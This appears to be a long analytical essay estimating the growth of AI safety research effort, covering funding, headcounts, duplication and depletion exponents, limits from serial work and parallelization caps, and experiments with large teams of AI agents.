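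The growth rate depends heavily on which research is judged relevant. Someone who thinks that most interpretability and robustness papers would matter little in a catastrophe should use a rate close to the growth in headcount. In either case, growth has slowed since 2025. Safety's share of accepted papers nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024, then rose by 46% from 2024 to 2025 and by 37% from 2025 to 2026.

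### Money and computing power

McAleese's count dates from September 2025, and funding has jumped since then. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

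Other funders are growing too. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and several entries are guesses. For example, the bulletin's $350 million for Longview Philanthropy comes from doubling the figure for the first half of the year. The $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation is also an estimate, and the foundation's AI resilience work includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

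Even so, when funding triples, research doesn't necessarily triple in the same year. Many grants cover several years, and some of the money pays for higher salaries or computing power. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, has 10 people in McAleese's list, and Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. At its 2025 size that would be $3.5 million per person per year, so most of the money must be for new staff, computing power or both. FAR.AI, which has 15 people in the list, obtained commitments of more than $30 million during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). In both cases the money came well before the researchers it will pay for.

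Governments also employ safety researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has 50 technical workers in McAleese's list, more than any other organisation, and another 25 in governance. The European AI Office, founded in 2024, has 50 people in non-technical roles.

Company budgets for computing power are far larger, but they don't show how much goes to safety. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of data on AI developers, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's computing spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling. If Anthropic devoted 1% of its spending to safety at that quarter's rate, this would come to almost $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that research and development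 took roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, but gives no figure for safety research.

Growth in computing power shouldn't be added to growth in staff. A researcher with four times as many chips can run more experiments but is still one researcher, and probably doesn't make progress four times as fast. The extra chips belong in k, as higher output per person, and including them in E as well would count the same improvement twice.

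### New researchers and the people who train them

Interest in joining the field is growing much faster than the field itself. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 essay, Ryan Kidd of MATS reports that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year for fellows and 2.2-fold for mentors, while deployed research talent grows only 1.25-fold. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times as large within eight years, which requires growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, it would become six times as large in that time.

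Kidd blames a shortage of training programmes and organisation founders. Hiring managers tend to point to a lack of experienced researchers. Because few senior researchers have time to supervise, organisations look for recruits who can already work independently and turn away junior people they might otherwise have trained. Money does little about this in the short run, because researchers need years to gain experience. Coefficient Giving reports a similar problem, saying that staff time is its main constraint.

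By one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year. If a quarter of them found full-time safety research jobs, the technical field as McAleese counts it would roughly double in one year. Either the field is about to grow much faster than it ever has, or most fellowships don't lead to a new full-time post. Some people complete more than one fellowship, and others return to academic or company jobs where they work on safety part of the time.

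Opinions differ on how good the new researchers are. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic of MATS claimed that half of its recent fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and that they contributed less than the early cohorts. But the programme's acceptance rate has fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3%. Both can be true, because a programme can select more strictly for research skill while its fellows come to know less about the risk. Kidd expects growth to increase overall impact even if the average quality of researchers fell.

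Inexperience affects the amount of effort more than its growth. Suppose that researchers count as half a person for their first two years and that nobody leaves. In a field that grows steadily by 21% a year, 32% of the staff have less than two years' experience, so effective effort stays 16% below headcount but also grows by 21% a year. Effective effort grows more slowly than headcount when the field's growth speeds up. If headcount growth jumps to 50% a year, the share of newcomers rises to 56% within two years, and effective effort grows by only 39% a year during that time.

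### How long the growth can last

Growth rates measured in a small field don't hold for long. At 21% a year, 600 researchers would become about 4,000 in ten years, which is plausible. At 50% they would become 35,000, and if they grew as fast as the number of safety papers, they would pass 900,000. Safety's share of papers at the three conferences can't keep rising by 37% a year either, because it would reach 100% in about eight years.

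Funding may sustain the current pace of growth for a while, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028. Eventually, growth in safety research has to slow towards that of research as a whole, which is 5% or less. This slowdown hardly matters for a delay of two or three years, but using a single constant n for a delay of ten years can overstate total effort several times over.

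### Low, middle and high growth rates

The table uses three yearly growth rates for the next five years, each followed by 5% growth. The exact timing of the slowdown is a guess. The second column gives the continuous rate, n.

| Yearly growth for five years | n | Effort after five years | Effort after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 15% | 0.14 | 2.0 times today's | 2.6 times |
| Middle: 25% | 0.22 | 3.1 times | 3.9 times |
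| High: 50% | 0.41 | 7.6 times | 9.7 times |

The low rate of 15% a year is based on McAleese's table, where technical staff grew by 16% a year from 2022 to 2025. The table leaves out all hiring by existing organisations, so the low rate assumes that the new money will mostly go into salaries and chips, and that a lack of senior staff will keep organisations from hiring much faster.

Several estimates suggest that research effort grows by about 25% a year. McAleese's fitted curve gives 21%, Kidd's figure for deployed talent is 25%, and the headcounts made in 2022 and 2025 imply 26%. These estimates are not fully independent, because McAleese used data from Kidd, but their main errors differ. The 21% excludes growth within organisations, while the 26% is partly due to organisations that the earlier list had left out.

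Research effort would grow by 50% a year only if the recent past is a poor guide. The case for this rate is that funding is roughly tripling in 2026, fellowships are producing several times more graduates than the field has been hiring, and conference papers linked to dedicated organisations have grown by about 63% a year. Counting outside researchers at half weight gives a similar number. But no headcount yet shows the dedicated field growing this fast. At that rate, more than half the workforce would have joined within the past two years, and the field would have to find enough supervisors.

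## Correcting for duplicated work and harder problems

A safety field that doubles in size will probably not lower risk twice as fast. Some researchers will repeat one another's work, so the duplication exponent a is below 1. The easier problems will also run out, so the depletion exponent β is above 0. People call both effects "diminishing returns", but only duplication depends on how many people work at once. If ten groups took turns, each could read the earlier groups' results and avoid repeating them, but they would still run out of easy problems.

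### Two fields with the same history

Two hypothetical safety fields have each grown by 21% a year for a long time, and each field's research lowers transition risk at a yearly rate of 5%. In one, nobody repeats anyone else's work (a = 1), but problems get harder quickly (β = 3.8). The other has heavy duplication (a = 0.5), but its problems get harder only half as quickly (β = 1.9). Even perfect records of effort and risk couldn't distinguish the two fields, because the settled rate, an/β, depends on the exponents only through their ratio, which gives both fields the same history.

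Now suppose that the risk is 50% and a government pays for ten times as many researchers for two years.

| | Uncrowded field | Crowded field |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate before the surge | 5% | 5% |
| Yearly rate just after it begins | 50% | 16% |
| Risk after two years of the surge | 33% | 39% |
| Risk if today's workforce does the same amount of work over 20 years | 33% | 29% |

With ordinary growth, the risk after two years would be 45% in either field, so the surge lowers risk by about twice as much in the uncrowded field. In the crowded field, the same number of researcher-years would lower risk far more if people spread them over two decades.

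The difference fades if the extra researchers stay and both fields keep growing by 21% a year. Each field would eventually have about 1.8 times the safety knowledge it would have had without the expansion, because that gain also depends on a/β. The separate values of a and β matter most for a short burst, such as a crash programme during a pause of a year or two.

### Depletion in the economy and in computer chips

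The best-known evidence on depletion comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) calculates research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some measure of technology by the number of researchers working to improve it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of male graduates, which gives the number of people the money could have hired.

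"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology in the United States as a whole by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by almost half. Each researcher therefore adds about a forty-first as much to the growth rate as in the 1930s. In semiconductors, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year, continuously compounded. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.

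If a is 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology improves. For chips, that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the article published in 2020. Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the whole economy, but depletion is much weaker there because chip technology has improved so much faster.

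Estimates of β for other fields vary widely. β is about 1 for the sales growth of individual firms and as high as 7.2 for corn yields. Two ways of counting research on cotton give 2.5 and −0.9, where a negative value means progress got easier. The whole-economy figure also depends on how one converts research spending into a number of researchers. In the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), β falls to 2.5 or 2.6 with other measures of wages.

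All these values assume that a is 1. Bloom and colleagues defended this assumption partly by arguing that less talented researchers earn less, so a count based on spending already gives them less weight. They also expected less duplication when a field grows gradually than when it doubles within a year. If so, an exponent that fits decades of steady growth may be too optimistic for a crash programme. Bloom and colleagues also noted that economists don't agree on a. Some have considered values above 1, since researchers can learn from one another.

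### Estimating both exponents at once

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate the exponents a and β together from the same American data. But research effort and productivity rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 67 yearly observations contained roughly as much information about the separate exponents as three unrelated observations would have.

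Their best fit was 1.33 for a and 5.4 for β, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. Those errors are large enough to allow for heavy duplication, for researchers who make one another more productive, or even for an a of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on growth. Their estimate of the ratio a/β is much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06 after they left out the fits with a negative a. But this precision depends on assuming that more research effort speeds up growth, which the data support only weakly.

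Other economists have found a different balance between the two effects. Erdil and colleagues cite one review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong duplication and another that found only weak depletion. If safety research follows that pattern, it is closer to the crowded field, and a surge in research effort would lower risk less than hoped.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set *a* at 3/4. At that value, a hundredfold increase in research effort within a year makes progress only about 30 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 21 times as many researchers. They took the value from a robustness check by Bloom and colleagues, and also cite evidence that *a* is above 0.5. They consider 3/4 conservative, especially for AI researchers. By one estimate, about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is a fall in average ability,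 because the most able people enter research first. Additional copies of an AI system would be as able as the earlier ones.

Lowering a to 3/4 also lowers β for the whole economy, from 3.1 to 2.4, because duplication now explains part of the fall in research productivity. The ratio a/β hardly changes, going from 0.32 to 0.31. Both exponents should therefore come from the same estimate, since combining an a of 3/4 with a β of 3.1 would normally count the same slowdown twice. The exception is when safety research effort is measured by headcount, which, unlike spending, gives a weak recruit the same weight as a strong one. If new recruits are less able on average, lowering a can correct for that without changing β.

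### Software research

Software should be a closer match for AI safety than corn or the whole economy, because the work is similar and many of the same people could do either. MacAskill and Moorhouse, relying on Erdil and colleagues, write that doubling research effort generally more than doubles software efficiency. In a steadily growing field, this means a/β is above 1.

They don't treat this as settled for AI research, and give roughly even odds that AI systems doing their own research would make software progress accelerate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines a version of the equation in which computing power stays fixed. In that version, runaway acceleration requires *a* to exceed β. Ord doesn't estimate the exponents, but shows that small changes in the form of the equation can turn runaway growth into slower growth.

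There are several reasons to distrust a high ratio for software. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, and an improvement may save far more computing power in a large program than in a small one. How to measure effort is also debatable. Someone studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the leading ones, or everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing. Researchers also get more computing power for their experiments every year, and leaving this out of the count of effort overstates how much the researchers themselves contributed. Erdil and colleagues found that there may be no measure of effort that fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

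### Borrowing the exponents for AI safety

The table applies these exponents to a safety field growing at a steady 21% and assumes that risk is inversely proportional to safety knowledge.

| Where the exponents come from | a/β | Yearly rate | Risk after ten years, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields, highest estimate (a = 1, β = 7.2) | 0.14 | 2.6% | 38% |
| US economy (a = 1, β = 3.1) | 0.32 | 6.1% | 27% |
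| US economy (a = 3/4, β = 2.4) | 0.31 | 6.0% | 28% |
| Sales of individual firms (a = 1, β = 1.1) | 0.91 | 17% | 9% |
| Software | above 1 | above 19% | below 7.5% |
| Transistors per chip (a = 1, β = 0.2) | 5 | 95% | below 0.01% |

The whole-economy figures give a yearly rate of about 6%. The earlier examples used 5% only as an illustration, so the closeness of the two numbers is not evidence for either.

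Using the 6% rate means assuming that halving the risk from AI is as hard as doubling the productivity of the American economy. With an a of 1 and steady growth, the workforce has to become 2^β times as large for each halving of risk. At a β of 3.1, that is 8.6 times as large, which takes about 11 years at 21% growth a year. With the chip figure, 15% more researchers would be enough to halve the risk, while the corn figure would require almost 150 times as many. The economic data don't show which of these figures is closest for AI safety.

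Part of the spread comes from the units. If engineers measured chips by the cube root of the number of transistors, β would triple to 0.6, although the research would be the same. Bloom and colleagues gave no β for medicine because the result would depend on the units. Medicine would have been a natural comparison for safety, since medical research also aims to make a bad outcome less likely.

We can test the 6% rate by projecting it backwards. If transition risk is 50% today and has been falling at 6.1% a year, it would have been 100% about 11 years ago and 126% in 2010, which is impossible. If risk has fallen steadily at that rate since 2010, it can be at most 40% today. People who think the risk is higher must believe that research had less effect in the early years, perhaps because there were so many ways to fail that preventing one barely reduced the risk. In that case, the field has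 no long record of steady risk reduction, and there is less reason to think the rate has settled.

The growth rate also has to use the same measure of effort as β. The β of 3.1 comes from spending divided by wages, which includes money for equipment, while the 21% is growth in headcount. Grants for technical safety have recently grown much faster than the number of staff. If spending divided by wages grew by 50% a year, the same β would eventually give a yearly rate of 13%. Cancer research shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Between 1975 and 2006, life-years saved per publication fell by a factor of only 1.2, but life-years saved per publication on a clinical trial fell by a factor of 4.8.

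### Increasing returns in a young field

Progress in a new field may get easier before it gets harder. In the cancer data that Bloom and colleagues studied, research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s. It then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each clinical-trial publication to just over one by 2006. AI safety could still be in the rising stage, because its researchers are building shared tools and training the first large group of supervisors, both of which make later work easier.

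While returns are increasing, β is negative and the yearly rate doesn't settle. If a field grows by 21% a year and starts with a rate of 5%, with a = 1 and β = −1, the rate would be 22% after five years. A risk of 50% would have fallen to 29%, instead of the 39% that a constant 5% rate would give. If returns kept increasing, the equation would bring the risk to zero in a little over eight years. That is hard to believe, so increasing returns can't go on for long. Someone who measured the rate during this stage and assumed it would last could badly overestimate how much a long delay lowers risk.

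New AI models may also keep a field young by giving researchers new tools and new problems. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes evidence of this from biology. After the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. Better tools raise the settled rate. If they make the same safety researchers 10% more productive every year, the rate at a β of 3.1 rises from 6.1% to 9.2%.

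New problems are a more doubtful benefit. A new kind of model may offer many easy discoveries because it has dangers that nobody has studied yet, so researchers could make rapid progress while total risk rises. New problems don't necessarily prevent depletion either. Bloom and colleagues found that research got harder overall as well as within individual products. Research productivity fell 41-fold in their figures for the whole economy, which include the new lines of work that inventors keep opening up.

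AI tools could also increase duplication, because researchers who consult similar systems may arrive at the same ideas. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers in the natural sciences in which researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. This suggests that *a* could fall as the tools spread, though a narrower range of topics doesn't prove that people repeated each other's work.

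### Data that would reveal the exponents

Estimating a and β for safety requires a measure of output, but the field has not agreed on one. Counting papers would give implausible results. The number of conference papers linked to dedicated safety organisations has grown by about 63% a year. If that number measured safety knowledge, transition risk would have fallen by 39% a year. With headcount growing by 21% a year, a/β would be about 2.6, far above the figure for the whole economy.

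For a better measure, researchers could apply their best methods each year to the same collection of AI models, some with deliberately planted faults, and record how many faults they miss. The collection would have to stay secret so that nobody could tailor methods to it. Someone would still have to judge how a fall in missed faults changes the chance of catastrophe.

The equation has three unknown constants (a, β and the scale c), so estimating them would require measuring the level of knowledge on at least four dates, even with perfect data. Because real data are noisy, many more dates would be needed. Extra years add little if effort and knowledge keep rising together, as they did in the American data.

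Sudden changes in effort are much more informative. If a topic with a yearly rate of 5% doubled its staff within a few months, the rate would jump to 10% with a = 1, but only to 7.1% with a = 0.5. Depletion is easiest to see when a topic stops growing. After five years with the same staff, the rate would be 2.6% in the uncrowded field and 3.4% in the crowded one. Researchers could also measure duplication directly by counting how often separate groups reach nearly the same result at about the same time, although this would miss unpublished failures.

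The rapid increase in safety funding in 2026 could provide some of these sudden changes. But funders usually expand the topics that look most promising, and those might have progressed faster anyway, so comparing them with neglected topics would make the estimate of a too high. A funder could avoid this by using a lottery to choose among equally good proposals on different topics, then tracking progress on both the topics that won and those that lost.

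## Allowing for work that must be done in sequence

Duplication and depletion slow research, but in the equation r = c × E^a × A^(−β), a large enough workforce can still produce any yearly rate. With a = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many people, and raising it 100-fold takes 10,000 times as many. *Serial work*, however, has steps that must follow one another, so adding people can't shorten it below some minimum time. If the most important safety research is serial, a model in which risk depends on calendar time may be more accurate than one in which it depends on researcher-years.

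### A minimum of 25 years

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, made this case with a toy model in 2022. In the model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that one person can finish in five years, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that different people can work on at the same time, but each piece takes 25 consecutive years.

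If all 1,000 person-years were freely divisible, a field of 600 people would need 20 months. In Soares's model it needs 25 years, as would a field of 60,000. Forty people would also finish in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and the other 36 each doing five short pieces in sequence. If a project contains W researcher-years of work and its longest chain of steps lasts S years, N people need at least W/N years and at least S years. Adding people therefore helps only while W/N is greater than S.

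Even a small share of serial work limits how much a larger team can speed up a project. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, puts the greatest possible speed-up at 1 divided by the serial share. Soares's whole project would take one person 1,000 years, and its longest serial chain is 2.5% of that, so no team can be more than 40 times as fast as one person. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) applies the law to AI agents that review code. If 80% of the review can run in parallel and coordination wastes a fifth of the agents' effort, eight agents are 3.1 times as fast as one, 16 are 3.8 times as fast, and no number of agents can be more than five times as fast.

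When research takes a minimum time, a long delay can be worth having even if a short one is not. If a safe launch requires every piece of the research, transition risk stays the same for 25 years and then disappears. With a starting risk of 50% and the mortality in Bostrom's model for people now alive, launching at once gives an expected 700 years of life. Waiting 25 years gives about 770, but waiting five years gives only about 620, because people die during the wait and the launch is no safer. The yearly reduction in risk measured before the 25 years are up is zero, which would wrongly favour launching at once, and the same problem arises with any threshold.

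Perhaps only part of the risk depends on the long chain. If half of it does, divisible research can bring a 50% risk down towards 25%, but no lower until someone completes the chain.

Soares reasoned his way to the 25 years from the history of mathematics and physics rather than from data, and thought the figure optimistic. Fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation then learns those concepts well enough to see their flaws, while still young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, it is unlikely to complete them in five years, however many people join. One reader estimated that demanding new fields take 30 to 40 years to mature, and couldn't think of any that had sped this up.

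Other readers rejected the comparison with mathematics. They pointed out that machine learning hasn't needed decades of new concepts, and that engineering speeds up greatly in wartime. A defender of Soares's view replied that a large workforce of engineers helps only once someone has worked out what to build, and that alignment hadn't reached that stage.

Mathematics has since become weaker evidence for long minimum times. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that AI agents had found it in 88 hours. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, the group that produced the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much using so many helped. The agents could also build on concepts that mathematicians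 had spent decades developing, whereas Soares worries about problems for which the right concepts don't exist yet.

Building advanced AI may also require serial steps, as one reader suggested to Soares. If it does, safety researchers get some of their serial time without any deliberate delay. If safety research needs 25 years of serial work and AI development needs 15, and both start today, a delay would have to supply only the last ten years. In the models of Binder and Bostrom, a launch is already possible, so the delay has to cover all the remaining serial safety work.

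### Researchers with separate visions

In 2023, Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He thought that people with the vision to open up a promising direction usually each open up a different one. He saw no synergy between the programmes of the alignment theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and thought that adding a third, John Wentworth, didn't really speed up either. He thought colleagues and support staff might make one such researcher about twice as fast. He had tried a few ways of getting several of them to work in the same direction and had failed.

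This is a stronger claim than a duplication exponent below 1, which still lets each extra person add something. In what Soares called a "crappy toy model", every leader's vision succeeds after 30 years of work. The first success comes 30 years after the first leader starts, and adding new leaders doesn't make it happen sooner.

A reader objected that a fixed 30 years is an odd assumption. Suppose instead that each search has the same chance of success at every moment and takes 30 years on average. One search succeeds at a rate of 1/30 per year, and n independent searches succeed at a rate of n/30, so the expected wait for the first success is 30/n years. The wait would be the same if everyone worked on one perfectly divisible project. If catastrophe is certain without a success, transition risk falls at a yearly rate of n/30, which is r = kE with searches in place of researchers.

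The result depends on how search times vary. Each row of the table gives a single search an average of 30 years.

| How long one search takes | Expected years to first success: 1 search | 10 searches | 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance of success at every moment | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Three steps in order, averaging 10 years each | 30 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| 20 years of groundwork, then 10 years on average | 30 | 21 | 20.1 |
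| Exactly 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Running searches in parallel helps because one of them may finish early. If every search takes exactly 30 years, running more of them saves no time. When the first 20 years are unavoidable groundwork, more searches can shorten only the last ten.

The three-step row assumes that the searchers don't share results. If they did, everyone could move on as soon as anyone completed a step, and ten searches would take three years instead of 9.7. Early progress in this row would also be a misleading guide to later progress. The yearly rate starts at zero because nobody can finish three steps at once, and with ten separate searches it rises to about 8% after five years and 20% after ten.

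Soares accepted that real research paths differ in length, so new people shorten the wait at least a little. Readers gave reasons to expect a larger effect. Failed searches reveal more about the problem, so later researchers can start closer to a solution. Some of the separation between paths may also come from the alignment community's habits, which can change, rather than from the difficulty of the problem. One reader pointed out that academics must build on earlier work to get published, while people who write about alignment online get more attention for inventing their own frameworks.

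The argument is also about the few people who set new directions. It applies less well to interpretability, alignment training, robustness and red-teaming, because groups in those areas can often use each other's tools and test results.

### A cap that rises with technology

Soares treats the minimum time as fixed, but better tools can shorten a step or let people do several steps at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, models this for research in general. In the model, current technology caps how much research effort people can use productively, and the cap rises as tools improve.

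Trammell's example is a robot factory whose engineers are trying to raise its productivity. Productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because someone has to think of an improvement, carry it out and test it, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many ideas in parallel, so the factory could make use of more engineers.

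Standard growth models, like the equation r = c × E^a × A^(−β), have no such cap. In Trammell's version, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the *parallelization technology* needed to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. That could change once AI systems do research, because the number of researchers could then grow extremely fast.

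Two bottlenecks keep the cap finite. One is that some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier steps. Extra computing power lets researchers run more experiments side by side, but each one still takes as long unless the chips get faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that running physical experiments in parallel produces more results but often doesn't shorten the wait for slow outcomes.

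The other bottleneck is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can find enough different things to do, learn from each other's results and combine them. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than humans, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time rise in the cap. But copies of one system also tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

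How fast the cap rises matters most when AI improves itself, since better AI then supplies more research effort, which produces still better AI. Trammell describes three cases:

- If the cap rises at least as fast as research effort, it never gets in the way, and the standard models are right about whether progress keeps accelerating.
- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the general level of technology, progress still accelerates without limit, but less quickly.
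- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a more gradual limit in a note, crediting the idea to Trammell. A growing workforce of AI researchers would do the most divisible tasks first, so each further task would be harder to divide. The duplication exponent a would then fall as the workforce grew, and a value measured in a small field would be too high for a large one.

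### What a cap does to the yearly rate

A cap requires one change to the conversion. If M is the largest amount of effort that the field can use in a year, then

r = c × min(E, M)^a × A^(−β)

Below the cap, nothing changes. Above it, extra researchers leave the yearly rate where it was.

The table shows the yearly rate just after a field of 600 people, with a rate of 5%, suddenly expands. The capped field can use at most 1,800 people.

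| Workforce | No cap, a = 1 | Cap of 1,800, a = 1 | No cap, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,800 | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% | 15% | 16% |
| 60,000 | 500% | 15% | 50% |

(These are continuous rates, so 500% means risk falls by more than 99% in a year.) After a tenfold expansion, the capped field and the field with heavy duplication have almost the same yearly rate, so someone who saw only that expansion couldn't tell them apart. A further tenfold expansion would triple the rate in the field with heavy duplication but leave it unchanged in the capped field.

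A cap weakens a crash programme most. In the uncrowded field, where a is 1 and β is 3.8, the tenfold surge for two years cut the risk from 50% to 33% without a cap. With a cap of 1,800 people, the risk falls only to 41%, because 4,200 of the 6,000 people make no difference.

Over a long delay, the cap's growth matters more than its present level. If the workforce grows by 21% a year and the cap by 10%, the workforce eventually reaches the cap, after which the yearly rate approaches am/β, where m is the continuous growth rate of the cap. With the same exponents, that is 2.5% a year, half the rate that headcount growth alone would give. If the cap doesn't rise at all, the rate declines as it would if the field had stopped hiring.

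Nobody has measured M for AI safety. The shortage of experienced supervisors acts as a low cap, which training could raise within a few years. The cap on experiments depends more on chips and research tools, which come mostly from the wider AI industry. A pause that also stopped progress on chips and tools could therefore keep that cap low while the field expanded.

### Looking for the cap with AI agents

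Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The problem could be training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The cap would be at the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the cap.

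Comparing groups over a fixed period only partly separates the effect of group size from the effect of problems getting harder over time, because a larger group gets further in the same period and so runs into harder problems. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same level would separate the two effects better.

*Agensh* (2026) comes close to Trammell's proposal. Groups of agents had six hours to reproduce existing software. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached 55%. Each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that. Returns were falling, but there was no sign of a point beyond which adding agents stopped helping.

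The same experiment gives a rough comparison of how long groups of different sizes took to reach the same point. The group of 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, while a group of eight first did so at the 90-minute check. If those times are about right, 16 times as many agents did the work three times as fast, so a is about 0.4. The checks were far apart, so the true value could be quite different. The agents also had an existing program to copy, whereas safety researchers often don't know what a solution would look like.

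Other experiments found limits with much smaller groups. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks but not on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch. Progress still levelled off when agents could communicate. After a team's rapid improvement ended, another 30 proposals from each agent raised its score by only 1.4%. Making the agents forget their earlier sessions helped, so part of the limit came from how they worked rather than from the problem.

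Coordination can add little overhead. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agent that directed the others used at most 0.51% of the text that the group processed, and the group made more progress with that direction than without it. This is evidence against coordination tightly limiting progress, at least for tasks that a computer can score automatically.

Tools have also let people use larger teams of agents. Dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described how 1,000 agents with a shared database had reproduced such a proof. The larger team also used a different model, so the increase in size can't be attributed to the database alone.

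Some formulas rule out a cap by assumption. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits the performance of an AI research system to the number of agents and the time they have. The researchers required their formula to approach a perfect score as the number of agents grows, however short the time. A good fit at ordinary team sizes is therefore no evidence that a huge team could finish in a minute. The formula also implies that agents are a poor substitute for time. Performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents multiplied by the logarithm of time, so if the logarithm of time halves, keeping the same score requires roughly squaring a large number of agents.

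Trammell also suggests looking at past improvements to NanoGPT. If two improvements work independently, different people could have found them at the same time. If one is useful only with the other, people probably had to find them in order. Safety researchers could study their own methods in the same way, without running a large experiment.

### Safety work that looks serial

Soares's rule of thumb is that observing how current systems behave divides easily among many people, while work that needs a good theory is more serial. Red-teaming is easy to divide, for example, because many people can attack the same system in different ways. Soares also thought that enough researchers working in parallel might learn to understand an artificial mind, though he doubted this would happen in practice.

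Many research programmes contain both sequential and parallel work. In interpretability, people may first have to discover a good way to describe what happens inside a type of model. Thousands of others can then apply it to different parts of the model. Researchers testing a new training method can try many variants at once, but they must wait for the results before designing the next round.

If a method needs ten rounds of improvement, and each round takes three months to train and test a large model, the work takes at least two and a half years. More researchers can try more variants in each round, which may reduce the number of rounds to six or seven, but they can't start a round before the previous one has finished. Using smaller models would make each round quicker, at the risk that the method fails on large ones.

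The minimum time is hardest to shorten for tests of dangers that develop slowly. Finding out whether an AI system stays safe during a year of ordinary use takes a year. A simulation could take less time, but someone would first have to show that it predicts what happens in real use.

### Faster thinking

AI systems could shorten serial work by thinking faster, even where adding more of them wouldn't help. If one of Soares's 25-year pieces of work consists entirely of thought, a researcher who thinks ten times as fast as a human would finish it in two and a half years, while a million researchers thinking at human speed would still need 25.

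The gain is smaller if part of the chain is waiting for experiments. If 15 of the 25 years are thought and ten are experiments, thinking ten times as fast cuts the total to 11.5 years, and thinking 100 times as fast cuts it to just over ten. After that, researchers can save much more time only by spending less of it on experiments. Faster chips would shorten training runs, and better theory might let researchers skip some experiments.

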